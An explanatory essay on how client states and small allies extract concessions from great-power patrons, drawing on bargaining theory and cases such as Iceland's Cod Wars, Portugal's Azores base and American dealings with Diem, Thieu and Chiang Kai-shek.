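# How small allies and client states gain leverage over great-power patrons

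## What do patron, client and leverage mean?

A patron is a strong state that gives a weaker one, its client, protection, money or arms and expects the client to align with it in return. Rome had clients, which it called friends, and during the Cold War the United States and the Soviet Union each had many. The patron has the larger army and economy and often gets its way, but clients have also won more aid, firmer promises and more freedom of action than their size would suggest. The political scientist Robert Keohane wrote in 1971 of "the big influence of small allies". Scholars still disagree about how, and how often, clients manage this.

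### Patrons, clients and allies

Some writers define a client more strictly. Sylvan and Majeski (2003), in *An Agent-Based Model of the Acquisition of U.S. Client States*, a computer simulation of how the United States acquires clients, set three conditions. The patron must consider the survival of the client's type of regime its legitimate concern, it must be willing to make a real effort to preserve that regime, and the dominant politicians in the client state must accept both facts as normal. In practice, the patron's attachés, advisers and embassy staff monitor the client's internal affairs with its permission, however grudging. By this definition, Sylvan and Majeski counted at least 60 American clients, including Britain, Canada and formally neutral Sweden.

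The strict definition would exclude a state like North Korea, which took aid from Moscow and Beijing in the same years, because Sylvan and Majeski hold that two patrons cannot oversee the same client for more than a limited time. The looser definition, protection in return for alignment, includes such cases. Sylvan and Majeski's account also suggests one source of client leverage. Because the patron cares most about keeping a certain kind of regime in place, the client can oppose it on many other issues, and this priority may even make the patron easier to blackmail.

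An alliance is more formal than a patron-client relationship. Rubin (2026), in *High, Dry and Allied*, defines it as an institution based on a formal agreement that obliges states to use military force, or to refrain from using it, in stated circumstances. The familiar kind is the defence pact, whose members promise to help one another against attack. Many clients are also treaty allies, and are then better called "small allies" or "junior allies", but a patron can supervise a client without promising to fight for it. Even a pact leaves some doubt about what help an ally will get. Article 5 of the NATO treaty commits each member to help an ally under attack by "such action as it deems necessary", which lets each member decide how to help.

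These arrangements last only if both sides benefit. *No longer what you used to be* (Caspersen and Gueudet, 2024), a study of territories that govern themselves without wide recognition, describes the tie between patron and client as unequal but mutually beneficial, with underlying tensions and a direction of influence that can shift. Caspersen and Gueudet see crises as both the most dangerous moments for such clients and their best chance for change, partly because a crisis reveals how committed each side is. Much of the evidence on client leverage comes from crises for the same reason.

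### Why superior resources do not settle the matter

Leverage is the ability to make the other side do something it would not otherwise do. Baldwin (1979) uses "power" in the same sense in *Power Analysis and World Politics*, and lists cases that are hard to explain if power is equated with size: how Arab governments could defy the United States, how a country as small as Israel could have so much influence on American policy, and how the world's greatest power could lose in Vietnam. He calls this the "paradox of unrealized power" and considers two ways to resolve it.

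There are two explanations for a strong state's failure to get its way with a weaker one. One is that it had the means but used them badly, through lack of skill or will. The other is that resources suited to one purpose do not carry over to another. Baldwin writes that the loser "had a great bridge hand but happened to be playing poker". Aircraft with nuclear weapons help to deter a nuclear attack, but they were no use for rescuing the *Pueblo*, the American intelligence ship that North Korea seized in 1968, at short notice.

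Baldwin prefers the second explanation, mainly because the first can't be disproved. An analyst can always blame a state's defeat on unskilled or weak-willed leaders and never ask whether its possessions were relevant. His sharpest example is a formula by Ray Cline, a former senior CIA official. Cline added up scores for population and territory, economic capability and military capability, then multiplied the total by a combined score for strategy and will. The United States scored 35 and the Soviet Union 67.5. The formula ignores who is trying to get whom to do what. Measured this way, a patron outscores its client on nearly every count, and each of the client's successes looks like an accident.

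The same money can pay any creditor, but Baldwin points out that politics has no such currency, and that a resource can even become a liability when the purpose changes. He would therefore have analysts assume that power is specific to a situation until someone shows otherwise. This is persuasive, but it rules out a bad prediction without supplying a better one. An analyst who knows that bombers will not make a client reform its army still does not know whether the client will reform it. Baldwin also wants analysts to include a state's likely commitment in their estimate of its power from the start, so a patron that hardly cares about an issue is weak on that issue.

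### Dependence and outside options

A better prediction was available from sociology. Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, argued that power belongs to a relationship and that to say "X has power" is empty until one adds over whom. His rule is short. The power of A over B equals the dependence of B on A:

P(A over B) = D(B on A)

P(B over A) = D(A on B)

A party's dependence rises with how much it wants what the other can provide, and falls as the same thing becomes available elsewhere, allowing for the difficulty and expense of getting it there. Someone building a house depends more on a lender the more he wants the house and the fewer other lenders there are. Emerson left the exact mathematical form of this relationship to be settled by experiment. Baldwin measures dependence in much the same way. A country depends on imported oil to the extent of what it would have to sacrifice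 to go without it, regardless of the price it pays.

There are two equations because the patron and client can each have power over the other. Emerson calls the difference between their power the power advantage. A client can therefore have considerable leverage over its patron and still be the weaker party overall. When the two depend on each other equally, neither has an advantage, but both can still exert strong pressure if each badly needs the other.

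The rule also implies exactly four ways to narrow a power advantage. The weaker side can want less of what the stronger side provides, find another provider, get the stronger side to place more value on what the weaker side offers, or cut off the stronger side's other sources. A client state might make do with less, court a rival power, make itself a symbol of the patron's prestige, or join with other clients so that the patron cannot simply replace one with another. Emerson distinguishes these from what he calls cost reduction, in which the weaker side changes its values until the demands hurt less. It remains just as exposed to the next demand.

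Suppose the relationship between a patron and its client is worth 100 to the two together. Each has an outside option, meaning what it is left with if they fail to agree. Suppose also that each side gets its outside option plus half of whatever remains.

| | Patron's outside option | Client's outside option | Gain to split | Client gets | Patron gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patron can manage without the client | 40 | 0 | 60 | 30 | 70 |
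| Client would go over to a rival | −40 | 0 | 140 | 70 | 30 |

In the first row, the patron would get 40 without an agreement, so only 60 is at stake and the client gets half, or 30. In the second, the patron would lose 40 if the client left for a rival, so 140 is at stake and the client gets 70. The client's share rises because its departure would hurt the patron more. Its army is the same, and its own outside option is still 0, so joining the rival would bring it nothing extra.

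With a total of 100, the client's share under this rule is 50 plus half the difference between its own outside option and the patron's. Because only the difference matters, a client that threatens to ruin itself gains only if the patron would lose more from a breakdown than the client would. If both sides would lose an extra 60, the shares do not change.

The equal split is an assumption, and real bargains also depend on patience and nerve. But the client would still gain under a less favorable split. If it could claim only a quarter of the gain, it would go from 15 to 35. The patron's belief matters more than the split, because an outside option changes the bargain only if the patron thinks the client would really take it. Credibility here means the degree to which others believe that a state will carry out its threat or promise. A regime that would not survive moving to the other side may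 not be believed when it threatens to do so.

### Abandonment and entrapment

Patrons and clients also bargain over the patron's commitment itself. Snyder's *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics* (1984) describes two risks that make it hard for allies to decide how firmly to back each other. Abandonment is an ally's failure to give support when its partner needs it. Entrapment is being drawn into a conflict because an ally, relying on the alliance, took risks it would not have taken alone. Snyder credits both concepts to Michael Mandelbaum's *The Nuclear Revolution* (1981). Reducing one risk tends to increase the other. A state that holds back to stay out of its ally's quarrels gives the ally reason to seek other partners, while a state that promises full support may embolden its ally.

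Snyder observes that a weak and ambiguous commitment gives a state bargaining power over its ally, while a firm and explicit one gives it leverage over its adversary. A patron that wants both faces a tradeoff, because the clear promise that deters the enemy also removes the fear that kept the client compliant. One way patrons try to manage this tradeoff is strategic ambiguity, which means deliberately leaving unclear whether and when they would fight.

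Snyder also distinguishes two kinds of dependence. Direct dependence is the need for an ally's help in one's own defence. Indirect dependence is an interest in keeping the ally out of an opponent's hands. The stronger partner usually has less direct and more indirect dependence. Snyder's example is the United States, which did not need Western Europe to defend American soil but did need it to contain the Soviet Union. The −40 in the table is indirect dependence. Snyder also uses dependence to explain why France, before 1914, had to enlarge its own commitment to tighten its alliance with Russia but extracted a firmer commitment from London to strengthen its tie with Britain. The balance of dependence favoured Russia in the first pair and France in the second.

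Snyder argued that the dilemma was weak in a world of two superpowers, because Western Europe's security interests dictated alignment with the United States whatever its governments felt. If that is right, a threat to change sides should carry little weight. But he limited the claim mostly to NATO and said that alliances outside Europe had somewhat different dynamics, so it may not apply to South Korea, Taiwan or North Korea. The fear of abandonment has since revived in Europe. Rubin traces the latest bout to Donald Trump's return to office in 2025 and his earlier suggestions that the United States might not defend allies that spend too little on defence. Weaker allies can also face abandonment and entrapment at once. Peh, Park and Paik (2026) examine how South Korea coped with both during the nuclear crises between Washington and North Korea in *Navigating the Twin Risks in Alliance Security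 Dilemma*.

Entanglement is a broader term than entrapment. It covers any case in which a state enters a conflict because an alliance commitment requires or invites it to. Priebe, Rooney and colleagues (2021), in *Do Alliances and Partnerships Entangle the United States in Conflict?*, describe two routes, in which the patron either fights to protect its reputation for keeping its word or comes to treat the ally's interests as its own. Neither requires the ally to have misbehaved. The choice of term can change the conclusion, since Priebe and colleagues find that entanglement contributed to American involvement in Korea, Vietnam and Libya, but that scholars have not identified a single American war that counts as entrapment.

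Moral hazard, a term from insurance, is the incentive behind entrapment: a party takes more risk because someone else will bear part of the loss. Benson and his co-authors (2013) compare a state that has an alliance treaty with an insured motorist who drives less carefully. But a client that doubts its patron will come to its aid may also deliberately risk disaster, to force the patron to intervene. This is not moral hazard, because the client has no insurance to rely on, though the patron may still end up in the war.

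### The test, and the channels

Most of these definitions depend on a comparison with what would have happened otherwise. Michael Beckley's *The Myth of Entangling Alliances* examines, according to a review on the scholarly forum H-Diplo | ISSF, how far alliances draw the United States into wars "it would otherwise avoid". Identifying leverage likewise requires comparing what the patron did with what it would have done without the client's pressure. In the table, the client that receives 70 has a leverage gain of 40, because it would have received 30 anyway. Emerson makes the general point that power becomes visible only if one party makes a demand that runs against the other's wishes. Aid that a patron wanted to give is therefore not evidence of leverage, however large the sum or loud the client's requests.

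The best evidence is therefore a patron's plans from before the pressure began, its officials' private reasons for giving way, and its treatment of similar clients that did not press. The test can err even with good archives. Client leaders like to claim credit for what they would have received anyway, and officials in the patron's capital may blame a troublesome ally for a policy they themselves favoured. A patron may also concede early to head off a threat that nobody has made yet. Emerson, who defines power as a potential, would count that as power, but it leaves no demand in the record. The test is therefore more likely to miss quiet leverage than leverage exercised through open demands.

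The main ways clients can press a patron act on different parts of the bargain. A threat to change sides, the prospect of the client's collapse, and reckless action that might start a war all worsen the patron's outside option, which is what it would be left with if the relationship ended. Reputation does the same if the patron believes that abandoning one client would lose it others. A client that threatens to build nuclear weapons improves its own outside option and worsens the patron's, because a bomb would partly replace the patron's protection and give the patron a new nuclear state to worry about. Lobbying changes how much the patron's own politicians want what the client offers, or how much refusing would hurt them.

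The seventh channel, greater attention, is compatible with Emerson's claim that the party that wants more is the weaker one, because the two claims concern different wants. A client that badly needs its patron's protection depends on the patron, but it may still care far more than the patron does about the matter in dispute, such as a border, a base or an aid bill. That concern makes the client resist longer, and Emerson measures power by how much resistance one side can overcome in the other.

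## How does a small ally win by caring more than its patron?

Keohane's 1971 article gave the classic account of how a client wins by caring more. It opened by comparing the United States to an elephant yoked to a team of lesser animals. Besides its five large industrial allies, the United States had defence pacts or close political ties with almost forty countries, and Keohane wrote that in many cases these smaller partners had managed to lead it.

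Keohane's explanation was that a small ally can concentrate on the few matters vital to it and neglect nearly everything else, while a great power has interests everywhere and must weigh each ally's demands against all the others. Wilcox (1967), in *The Influence of Small States in a Changing World*, had already argued that small states gained more from American aid than the United States did. He attributed this partly to the Cold War, but mainly to the fact that small states bargained for specific interests and great powers for general ones. A single concession rarely does much damage to a general interest, such as containing the Soviet Union, so the patron has no obvious point at which to stop conceding.

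A small ally can also deal separately with different parts of the patron's government. *Small States, Great Power?* (Long 2017) summarises Keohane as arguing that American foreign policy was open enough for small-state leaders to court narrow bureaucratic interests or appeal to the country's missionary zeal. For example, an air force that needs a runway has its own reasons to stay on good terms with the leader who controls it, even if the diplomats dislike him.

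Keohane wrote from Washington's point of view. Fifty years later, *Influencing the United States* (James 2022) reworked his list from the junior ally's side under three headings: bargaining, lobbying (direct, indirect or through a diaspora) and bonding (political or institutional). Caring more should matter most in bargaining, because bargaining tests which government can hold out longer.

### Intensity and attention

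"Caring more" can mean greater intensity or greater attention. Intensity is how much the outcome matters to a government, shown by what it would give up for it. Attention is how many senior officials work on the issue, and for how long. The two often go together, but a patron's senior officials may not think about a vital military base because its lease has years to run.

A client that cares more intensely about an issue holds out longer, which in the bargaining example would shift the split in its favor without changing either side's outside option. A client that pays more attention to the issue knows it better and can choose when to act. Long cites Christopher Darnton's argument that Latin American governments can shape the agenda while Washington is occupied elsewhere, then offer their own interpretations and solutions when American officials return to the subject.

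Political scientist Brantly Womack, who developed his theory of asymmetric relationships largely from the history of China and Vietnam, explains that the smaller side watches closely and the larger side only now and then because the relationship makes up a much larger share of the smaller side's foreign affairs. Womack does not see this as purely an advantage for the smaller side, which may mistake the larger side's carelessness for a hostile plan.

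William Habeeb's 1988 study of how weak nations negotiate with strong ones dealt more directly with intensity. He separated a state's total resources from its power on the issue in dispute, which depends on its alternatives to a deal, its commitment to the outcome it wants, and how far it can bring that outcome about by itself. Commitment strengthens a state when it comes from aspiration but weakens it when it comes from need, which fits Emerson's view of dependence. *Small State Foreign Policy* (Thorhallsson and Steinsson 2017) draws on Habeeb to explain why small states sometimes win wars. They may spend more on the fight than the large state is willing to.

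Shin, Moon and Izatt argue in *How Weaker Allies Get Their Way* that South Korea won concessions from the United States in two disputes mainly because South Koreans paid more attention to them than Americans did. The first dispute began after an American military vehicle ran over and killed two schoolgirls in 2002, and the second was over imports of American beef in 2008. South Koreans protested in large numbers both times. Shin had earlier measured the gap in attention. Writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, he reported that the South Korean newspapers he surveyed published four times as many articles on relations between the two countries as the American ones did from 1994 to 2003.

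However, newspaper articles are a rough proxy for the time officials spend, and the protests raised intensity as well as attention, since no government in Seoul could easily back down in front of an angry public. We therefore cannot tell from the two cases whether attention or intensity explains the outcomes. Small states also don't always have enough officials to pay close attention. Thorhallsson and Steinsson quote a report on newly independent Tuvalu, where in one ministry only the minister and his secretary had been educated beyond primary school. A patron could assign more people to almost any question than such a state has in its whole foreign service.

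### Iceland and the Keflavik base

Iceland used the American need for Keflavik, an air base on Icelandic territory, to win fishing disputes with Britain. Between 1952 and 1976 it extended its fishing limits from three nautical miles to four, then 12, 50 and finally 200. British boats had fished off Iceland since the fourteenth century, and the extensions led to a series of confrontations known as the Cod Wars. Steinsson judges that Iceland "essentially won" four disputes against a great power.

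In the first, Britain banned Icelandic fish. Johannesson (2003) describes how the ban hurt until the Icelanders found other buyers, above all the Soviet Union, which signed a large oil-for-fish agreement in 1953. Iceland was a founding member of NATO, and about a fifth of its voters supported socialists sympathetic to Moscow. Washington became alarmed and put pressure on Britain.

The threat was more explicit in the dispute of 1971–73. Vasquez and Owsiak record that Iceland threatened to leave NATO and evict American forces from Keflavik, while the two countries' ships harassed each other at sea and domestic politics in both encouraged escalation. Britain conceded. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *The Cod Wars and Lessons for Maritime Counterinsurgency* reports that in the last dispute, Iceland broke off diplomatic relations with Britain after the Royal Navy returned to the contested waters,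 and that this finally brought NATO in. It also credits Iceland with a national unity and will to fight that Britain could not match.

The case fits Habeeb's scheme well, and he used it as an example. Iceland had another market for its fish, it could send patrol boats into the disputed waters, and it cared intensely about the result. It also concentrated on a few issues, as Keohane would predict. During the Cold War it had no representative on some NATO committees, and its government did not want to change that.

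Yet Britain gave up the fish, while the United States, whose protection Iceland relied on, only had to put pressure on another ally, a smaller sacrifice than losing Keflavik. The case shows that a client can get its patron to press a third country, which is easier than getting it to sacrifice something of its own. Keflavik may also have mattered less than the sequence of events suggests. Countries were moving towards 200-mile zones in the 1970s anyway, and Britain could hardly use its full naval strength against a fellow member of NATO.

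### Portugal and the Azores lease

Portugal's demand conflicted with United States policy. John F. Kennedy had criticised European colonialism in Africa during his presidential campaign. The task force he sent there in December 1960 called Portuguese rule "intolerable" and advised him that the harm of staying silent about Portugal's colonies outweighed any short-term strategic considerations. Armed revolt began in Angola in February 1961. In March the United States voted with the Soviet Union for a Security Council resolution that called on Portugal to reform. The resolution failed, with five votes in favour and six abstentions.

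Rodrigues's *About-Face* traces the reaction through Portuguese and American archives. António Salazar, Portugal's dictator, first retaliated on a smaller matter by refusing an American request to install a radar on Madeira that could detect Soviet and Chinese nuclear tests. He wrote that Portugal should do nothing for now to aggravate the Americans, but that refusing would show legitimate resentment and "encourage them to be prudent". The refusal had little immediate effect, and the United States voted for resolutions on Portuguese colonialism four more times by January 1962.

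Salazar had more to bargain with in the Azores, Portuguese islands in the mid-Atlantic where American forces used a base at Lajes. Their peacetime rights there ended on 31 December 1962. In *Memorandum From Secretary of State Rusk to President Kennedy*, written that June, Rusk (1962) called American interest in the base "the only lever" by which Portugal could hope to change the administration's African policy. He expected constant pressure before and after the deadline.

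Rusk planned to ask for a simple five-year extension, try to keep Africa out of the talks and offer no concession at the start, since offering one would look weak. The Defense Department meanwhile prepared a package of military aid to meet the requests it expected from Portugal. If the talks failed, the United States would have to withdraw. It would keep the right to use the islands in wartime and to pass through them for as long as NATO lasted, but it could no longer station tankers and other vital equipment there in peacetime.

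Rodrigues writes that from the middle of 1962 the Kennedy administration retreated to a more complacent attitude towards Portuguese rule in Africa, mainly because of the Azores base and Portugal's refusal to compromise. In November 1963 Portugal's foreign minister, Franco Nogueira, urged Kennedy to change his policy. Kennedy answered that he could not go down to the valley again less than two years after climbing the mountain, though Rodrigues notes that he had already retreated.

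The evidence for leverage is better here than in Iceland's case. The task force's report shows what the administration meant to do before Portugal applied pressure, and Rusk's memorandum shows its private reasoning. Portugal wanted a positive public stance from Washington but got only quieter criticism. Part of the effect also came before Portugal made any demand. In March 1961, Rusk sent the American ambassador to tell Salazar about the new policy, warning the ambassador not to provoke a reaction that might affect the Azores.

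The case also supports Womack's point about attention. In 1961 Nogueira complained to the ambassador that the Americans were handling a matter of vital importance to Portugal in a "casual manner." The Portuguese came to believe that the United States secretly wanted to destroy their position in Africa, and they claimed to have documents proving it. Rusk thought this suspicion baseless, although American officials had received the Angolan rebel leader Holden Roberto.

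### When the patron starts paying attention

One objection to Keohane is that a great power's neglect is temporary. Once a dispute becomes a crisis, the patron can assign its best people, and it has far more of them than the client does. If the client was winning because nobody in the patron's capital was paying attention, its advantage should shrink.

In the 1962 Azores dispute, by contrast, closer American attention helped Portugal. Rusk took up the matter himself, wrote to the president, planned two days of talks in Lisbon and had his department brief American missions across NATO. At about the same time, the United States began to retreat from its criticism of Portugal over Angola. Closer attention made American officials more aware of the base's value, and they decided they wanted it more than they wanted to criticise Portugal. The Cuban missile crisis followed in October, two months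 before the base agreement ran out. CEI-Iscte's *Portugal and the Cuban Missile Crisis* describes a direct impact on relations between the two countries. A confrontation in the Atlantic could only make the base more valuable and the United States keener to keep it. The agreement expired without renewal, but Salazar let the Americans stay, so they still faced the threat of eviction.

In October 1973, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours, Washington wanted to refuel aircraft carrying arms to Israel at the Lajes air base in the Azores, as the telegrams listed in the U.S. State Department's *Portugal, 1973–1976* show. Portugal hesitated and tried to get arms in return. Henry Kissinger recalled in his memoirs that he drafted a letter from President Nixon threatening to leave Portugal to its fate in a hostile world, and that the Portuguese gave way. The United States was paying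 more attention than it had in 1962 and cared more about the outcome, and it could threaten something Portugal badly needed. In 1962 the Americans had been asking for years of access and had ruled out opening with threats or concessions.

Iceland benefited from its patron's attention. American and NATO leaders cared little about cod but a great deal about the base at Keflavik, so each escalation at sea drew in powerful people who wanted the dispute to end and could press Britain to end it. Closer attention from a patron therefore removes only the advantage a client gained from being neglected. If the client holds something the patron really needs, that attention may make the patron more willing to concede.

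### Is the influence worth its cost?

James asks whether these tactics are worthwhile for junior allies. Each has drawbacks as well as benefits, and he wants allies to recognize both. Keohane didn't need to address this question because he was writing about how the allies' influence affected the United States.

Iceland probably gained more than it lost. It put its protection at risk and came to rely partly on Soviet trade, but it won control of the fishing grounds on which its economy depended. Portugal did much worse. Lisbon never took up Washington's offer of economic aid tied to reform in Africa. Salazar used his best bargaining asset to protect a colonial policy, and Portugal went on fighting in Africa for more than a decade. Nogueira had warned the Americans in 1961 that no Portuguese government could survive the loss of the overseas territories. In April 1974, army officers who were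 tired of the wars to keep those territories overthrew the regime.

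## Can a government gain leverage from being close to collapse?

A government that is losing a civil war may have nothing to offer a patron that compares with the bases the United States wanted in Iceland and Portugal. Yet some such governments have drawn more and more aid while ignoring most of what the patron asked in return. Schelling (1956) explained in *An Essay on Bargaining* that a government too weak to collect taxes, control its balance of payments or unite its people for their own defence may receive help that it would be denied if it could manage its own affairs.

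### Coercive deficiency

Schelling took the term "coercive deficiency" from Arthur Smithies, an economist who studied the American federal budget. An agency practises it by deliberately spending its yearly allowance so early that nobody can refuse its request for more. Schelling related such cases to the legal doctrine of the "last clear chance", which recognises that one party to an accident may lose the power to prevent it before the other does. If one driver is going too fast to stop and a second driver knows it, the second has to give way. A government that can no longer save itself puts its patron in the second driver's position.

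In ordinary bargaining, being close to collapse would weaken a client, which should then accept almost any terms. Suppose that if the relationship broke down, the client would lose 100 and the patron would lose 40. The client's loss is larger because its leaders would fall from power and perhaps be killed. Under the equal split used earlier, the client would get only 20 of the 100 that the relationship is worth.

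But that calculation assumes that the patron would withhold aid. Suppose the client refuses to reform, and the patron would lose 30 by sending aid anyway and 40 by letting the client fall. The patron will send the aid. A client that foresees this has no reason to reform, because it does not expect the breakdown in which it would lose 100. If sending aid meant a loss of 50, the patron would do better to let the client fall, and the client would have to offer something to change the patron's mind. Being close to collapse therefore helps a client only when it does not believe the patron's threat to withhold aid.

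The example also assumes that the aid works. If the client would fall anyway, a patron that sends aid loses 70 instead of 40. To gain leverage, the client has to convince the patron that it will fall without aid and that aid would save it.

A government that is really close to collapse is more persuasive than one that only pretends to be. Someone who threatens to do something that would hurt himself usually has no incentive to carry it out, so others may not believe him. Schelling thought a man who says he will stab himself on the porch unless the householder gives him $10 would be more likely to get the money if his eyes were bloodshot. A failing government doesn't need to convince anyone that it would choose to collapse, because it may collapse anyway. This makes leverage hard to distinguish from incompetence, since the patron's officials may be unable to tell whether a ruler neglects reforms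 because he knows the patron will pay regardless or because he can't carry them out.

A patron can protect itself by paying in small instalments, the remedy Schelling mentions for overspending agencies. It can also arrange in advance to be unable to pay. Schelling observed that American negotiators have a firmer position when a law limits what they may offer and Congress will not meet in time to change it.

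### Diem and the reforms of 1961

When Kennedy took office in January 1961, South Vietnam's president, Ngo Dinh Diem, was fighting communist insurgents, the Viet Cong. *The Kennedy Commitments and Programs, 1961*, a volume of the Pentagon Papers, covers the bargaining between the two governments that year. The Pentagon Papers are a secret history of the war that the Defense Department compiled later in the decade. Eight days after his inauguration, Kennedy approved a plan to pay for 20,000 more South Vietnamese soldiers and to train and equip the Civil Guard, an auxiliary force. The plan would add about $41 million to a $220 million aid programme.

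In return, the Americans wanted Diem to simplify the command of his army, which was split among 42 officials who each reported directly to him. They also urged him to bring opposition leaders into his cabinet and give the National Assembly some power. Diem had a reason to keep command divided, because paratroopers had tried to overthrow him in November 1960 and a general who controlled the whole army could have done so more easily. The talks lasted from February to May. Diem promised action on some points and issued a few decrees, but he did not really follow through on any of them.

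In May the Americans stopped pressing Diem for reform and tried to win his confidence instead. A new ambassador, Frederick Nolting, arrived with instructions to get on Diem's "wavelength". The Pentagon Papers attribute the change mainly to Laos, where the United States was retreating towards a coalition government and wanted to show that it would not retreat in Vietnam too. Over the summer Washington agreed to pay for another 30,000 South Vietnamese soldiers, but the friendlier approach produced no more reform than pressure had.

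Viet Cong attacks rose sharply in September, and Diem asked for a defence treaty. Kennedy sent two members of his staff, General Maxwell Taylor and Walt Rostow, to Saigon. Taylor recommended sending American troops, mainly army engineers, to the flooded Mekong delta, and placing Americans throughout Diem's government and army. Another volume of the Pentagon Papers quotes him as wanting them to serve "as friends and partners", showing the Vietnamese how to do the job without doing it for them. Kennedy put off the decision on combat troops. The Pentagon historians thought one obvious argument for waiting was that it might give him leverage over Diem, though nobody wrote that argument down.

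Kennedy offered helicopters, advisers and other support, but this time he demanded reforms and a share in South Vietnam's decisions in exchange. Nolting put these terms to Diem on 17 November, according to his telegram in the State Department records. Diem replied that his country did not want to be a protectorate. Three days later his aide Nguyen Dinh Thuan told Nolting that Diem was "very sad and very disappointed" and wondered whether the Americans were getting ready to abandon Vietnam as, in his view, they had abandoned Laos. Nolting hoped this was only a bargaining tactic.

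Kennedy settled for promises that fell well short of making aid conditional on reform. The Pentagon historians called the American bargaining position "feeble", because Washington could not contemplate another defeat in Southeast Asia so soon after Laos. Kennedy had removed from his decision paper a statement that the United States was committed to preventing the loss of South Vietnam. This gave him little protection, since his administration acknowledged in its instructions to Nolting that the new programme would itself put much more American prestige at stake.

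The record shows that Kennedy set conditions in mid-November and later retreated from them, which meets part of the test for leverage. It is less certain why he retreated. Diem's expressions of disappointment did not get him the troops, but if he was trying to escape the reforms, he got just what he wanted, as the Pentagon historians noted. But Kennedy had also asked for the opinion of John Kenneth Galbraith, the economist who was then his ambassador to India. After three days in Saigon, Galbraith reported that there was hardly any chance of the reforms leading to real change and that bargaining with Diem was a waste of effort. Diem's record of broken promises may thus have helped him by persuading the Americans that new promises were not worth demanding.

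### The coup of 1963 and what followed

Galbraith's advice was also a threat to Diem, who did not know of it. Galbraith thought that, under a moderately effective government, a quarter of a million soldiers and militiamen should be able to defeat at most 18,000 lightly armed insurgents, and he wanted the United States to encourage a military coup. Nolting's predecessor had already asked Washington twice in 1960 whether it would sooner or later have to replace Diem. Even if the United States could not accept the fall of South Vietnam, it could accept Diem's removal if someone else could run the war.

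Kennedy had no urgent reason to consider this until the summer of 1963, when Diem's repression of Buddhist protesters caused a crisis. *Time*'s account of the Pentagon Papers, *The Nation Round Two What the New Documents Show*, describes American officials debating whether to coax Diem into reforms or back a coup. The United States first conspired with the plotters, then drew back from an active role, and finally stood by while they acted. The plotters killed Diem and his brother Ngo Dinh Nhu on 2 November. In Emerson's terms, Washington had become less dependent on Diem because it thought it could get the same thing elsewhere.

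The coup did not make Saigon easier to influence, however. Further coups replaced one government after another, and by the spring of 1965 the army was in steep decline. Even so, the Pentagon Papers found no serious debate in Washington about changing American objectives. Saigon was not reforming, and more aid and advice did not seem to help. By the Papers' account, officials concluded that they had nothing left to try except pressure on North Vietnam. The United States began sustained bombing of the North and sent combat troops to the South. It had 170,000 there by the end of 1965 and almost half a million by the end of 1967.

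American demands on Saigon shrank as the American contribution grew. Several attempts to make the government more effective had backfired in 1964, and the Pentagon Papers describe officials in Washington and the embassy as generally preferring to leave well enough alone from 1965 to 1967. South Vietnam's governments in these years were weaker than Diem's had been, received far more help and faced few demands, which is probably the best evidence of coercive deficiency in this case. Washington may have demanded little partly because American troops were now doing much of the fighting and it cared less whether Saigon's army improved. But doing the fighting also gave the Americans more to lose if they left, and Saigon had less reason to fear that they would.

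### Thieu and the draft peace of 1972

Nguyen Van Thieu, South Vietnam's president from 1967, had already resisted Washington once by staying away from peace talks shortly before the American election of 1968. In October 1972 Kissinger, then Nixon's national security adviser, brought him a draft agreement with North Vietnam, which Thieu rejected because it would let Northern troops stay in the South while the last American troops went home.

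Nixon did not want a public break with an ally just before the November election, so he delayed signing, sent Kissinger back to the North Vietnamese with Thieu's objections and rushed arms to Saigon. In January 1973, after heavy bombing of the North and further talks, Nixon wrote to Thieu that the United States would sign without him if necessary and would then end its aid. Thieu gave way and accepted terms close to those he had rejected in October.

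Nixon's threat was believable, unlike Kennedy's. To carry out his threat, Kennedy would have had to let South Vietnam fall. Nixon could sign without Thieu and still bring home the remaining soldiers and the American prisoners of war, which was most of what he wanted from the agreement. He also had the advantage Schelling saw in having one's hands tied by a legislature, because he could warn that Congress, which had nearly run out of patience with the war, would cut off funding if Thieu blocked peace.

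Thieu gained three months, a large delivery of weapons and Nixon's private promise to respond with force if North Vietnam broke the Paris peace agreement. Congress made the promise impossible to keep by banning American combat in Indochina from August 1973. North Vietnam conquered the South in April 1975.

### Why Chiang Kai-shek could not do the same

Chiang Kai-shek, the leader of Nationalist China, at first benefited from his weakness. In 1944, as Japanese armies advanced deep into China, President Franklin Roosevelt pressed him to put Joseph Stilwell, the senior American general there, in command of all Chinese forces. Chiang refused and demanded Stilwell's recall, which Roosevelt granted in October. American officials had long worried that China might collapse or make peace with Japan, which would free hundreds of thousands of Japanese soldiers to fight elsewhere. Roosevelt gave up something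 he wanted, but he also declined to put another American in command of the Chinese forces, because the military situation had become so bad that he did not want the United States to take responsibility for it.

After Japan's defeat, President Truman sent General George Marshall to arrange a coalition between the Nationalists and the Communists. When fighting spread in the summer of 1946, Marshall stopped arms shipments to Chiang. The embargo lasted until May 1947 and did not change Chiang's policy. His forces were advancing for much of that time, and in December 1946 he told Marshall that he could destroy the Communist forces within months. So a patron may carry out its threat and still not change the client's policy if the client is confident that it can manage without the aid or that the patron will soon relent.

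By 1948 Chiang was losing, and his need for help was real. Marshall, now secretary of state, told Congress that to defeat the Communists the United States would virtually have to take over the Chinese government and run its army and economy. Congress still voted about $400 million that spring, some of which Chiang could spend on arms, though this was far less than Marshall thought victory required. The aid owed much to Chiang's friends in Congress, whose votes the administration wanted for its programme of aid to Europe. Chiang's wife came to Washington at the end of the year to ask for more, but Truman turned her down, and by the end of 1949 Chiang had fled to Taiwan.

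In the numerical example, Truman's aid to Chiang would have cost more than 40, and it would probably have failed, since the Communist armies had grown as large as Chiang's. American planners could also accept losing China because they put Western Europe and Japan first. Diem faced fewer than 20,000 guerrillas, and American officials in 1961 believed that a modest programme could save him, which helped him get aid as much as his weakness did.

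Chiang's defeat probably also strengthened the position of later clients. Truman's opponents blamed him for "losing" China, and his successors wanted to avoid the same accusation over Vietnam. They also feared that one defeat would lead to others. The two cases are therefore not independent, because when Kennedy's officials negotiated with Diem, they knew what had happened to Truman.

### Aid without survival

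Brookings' *Economic Logic of the Alliance Curse* (2008), a chapter on American alliances with autocrats, treats Chiang, Diem and Thieu as examples of a general pattern. Aid replaces money that a ruler would otherwise have to raise at home, so he has less need to build a working administration or win broad support. His country becomes less stable, and the patron then keeps supporting him for fear that his successor would be worse, which the chapter calls a "commitment trap".

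Its figures on low-income countries fit the idea that a patron's fears decide how much a bad government can get. The most corrupt fifth of these countries received two-thirds of American aid from 1985 to 1989, less than 10 per cent after the Cold War, and 39 per cent after the attacks of 11 September 2001. But the figures can't show that corruption or weakness attracted the money, because Washington may have wanted allies in particular places, such as Pakistan, and accepted whatever governments it found there.

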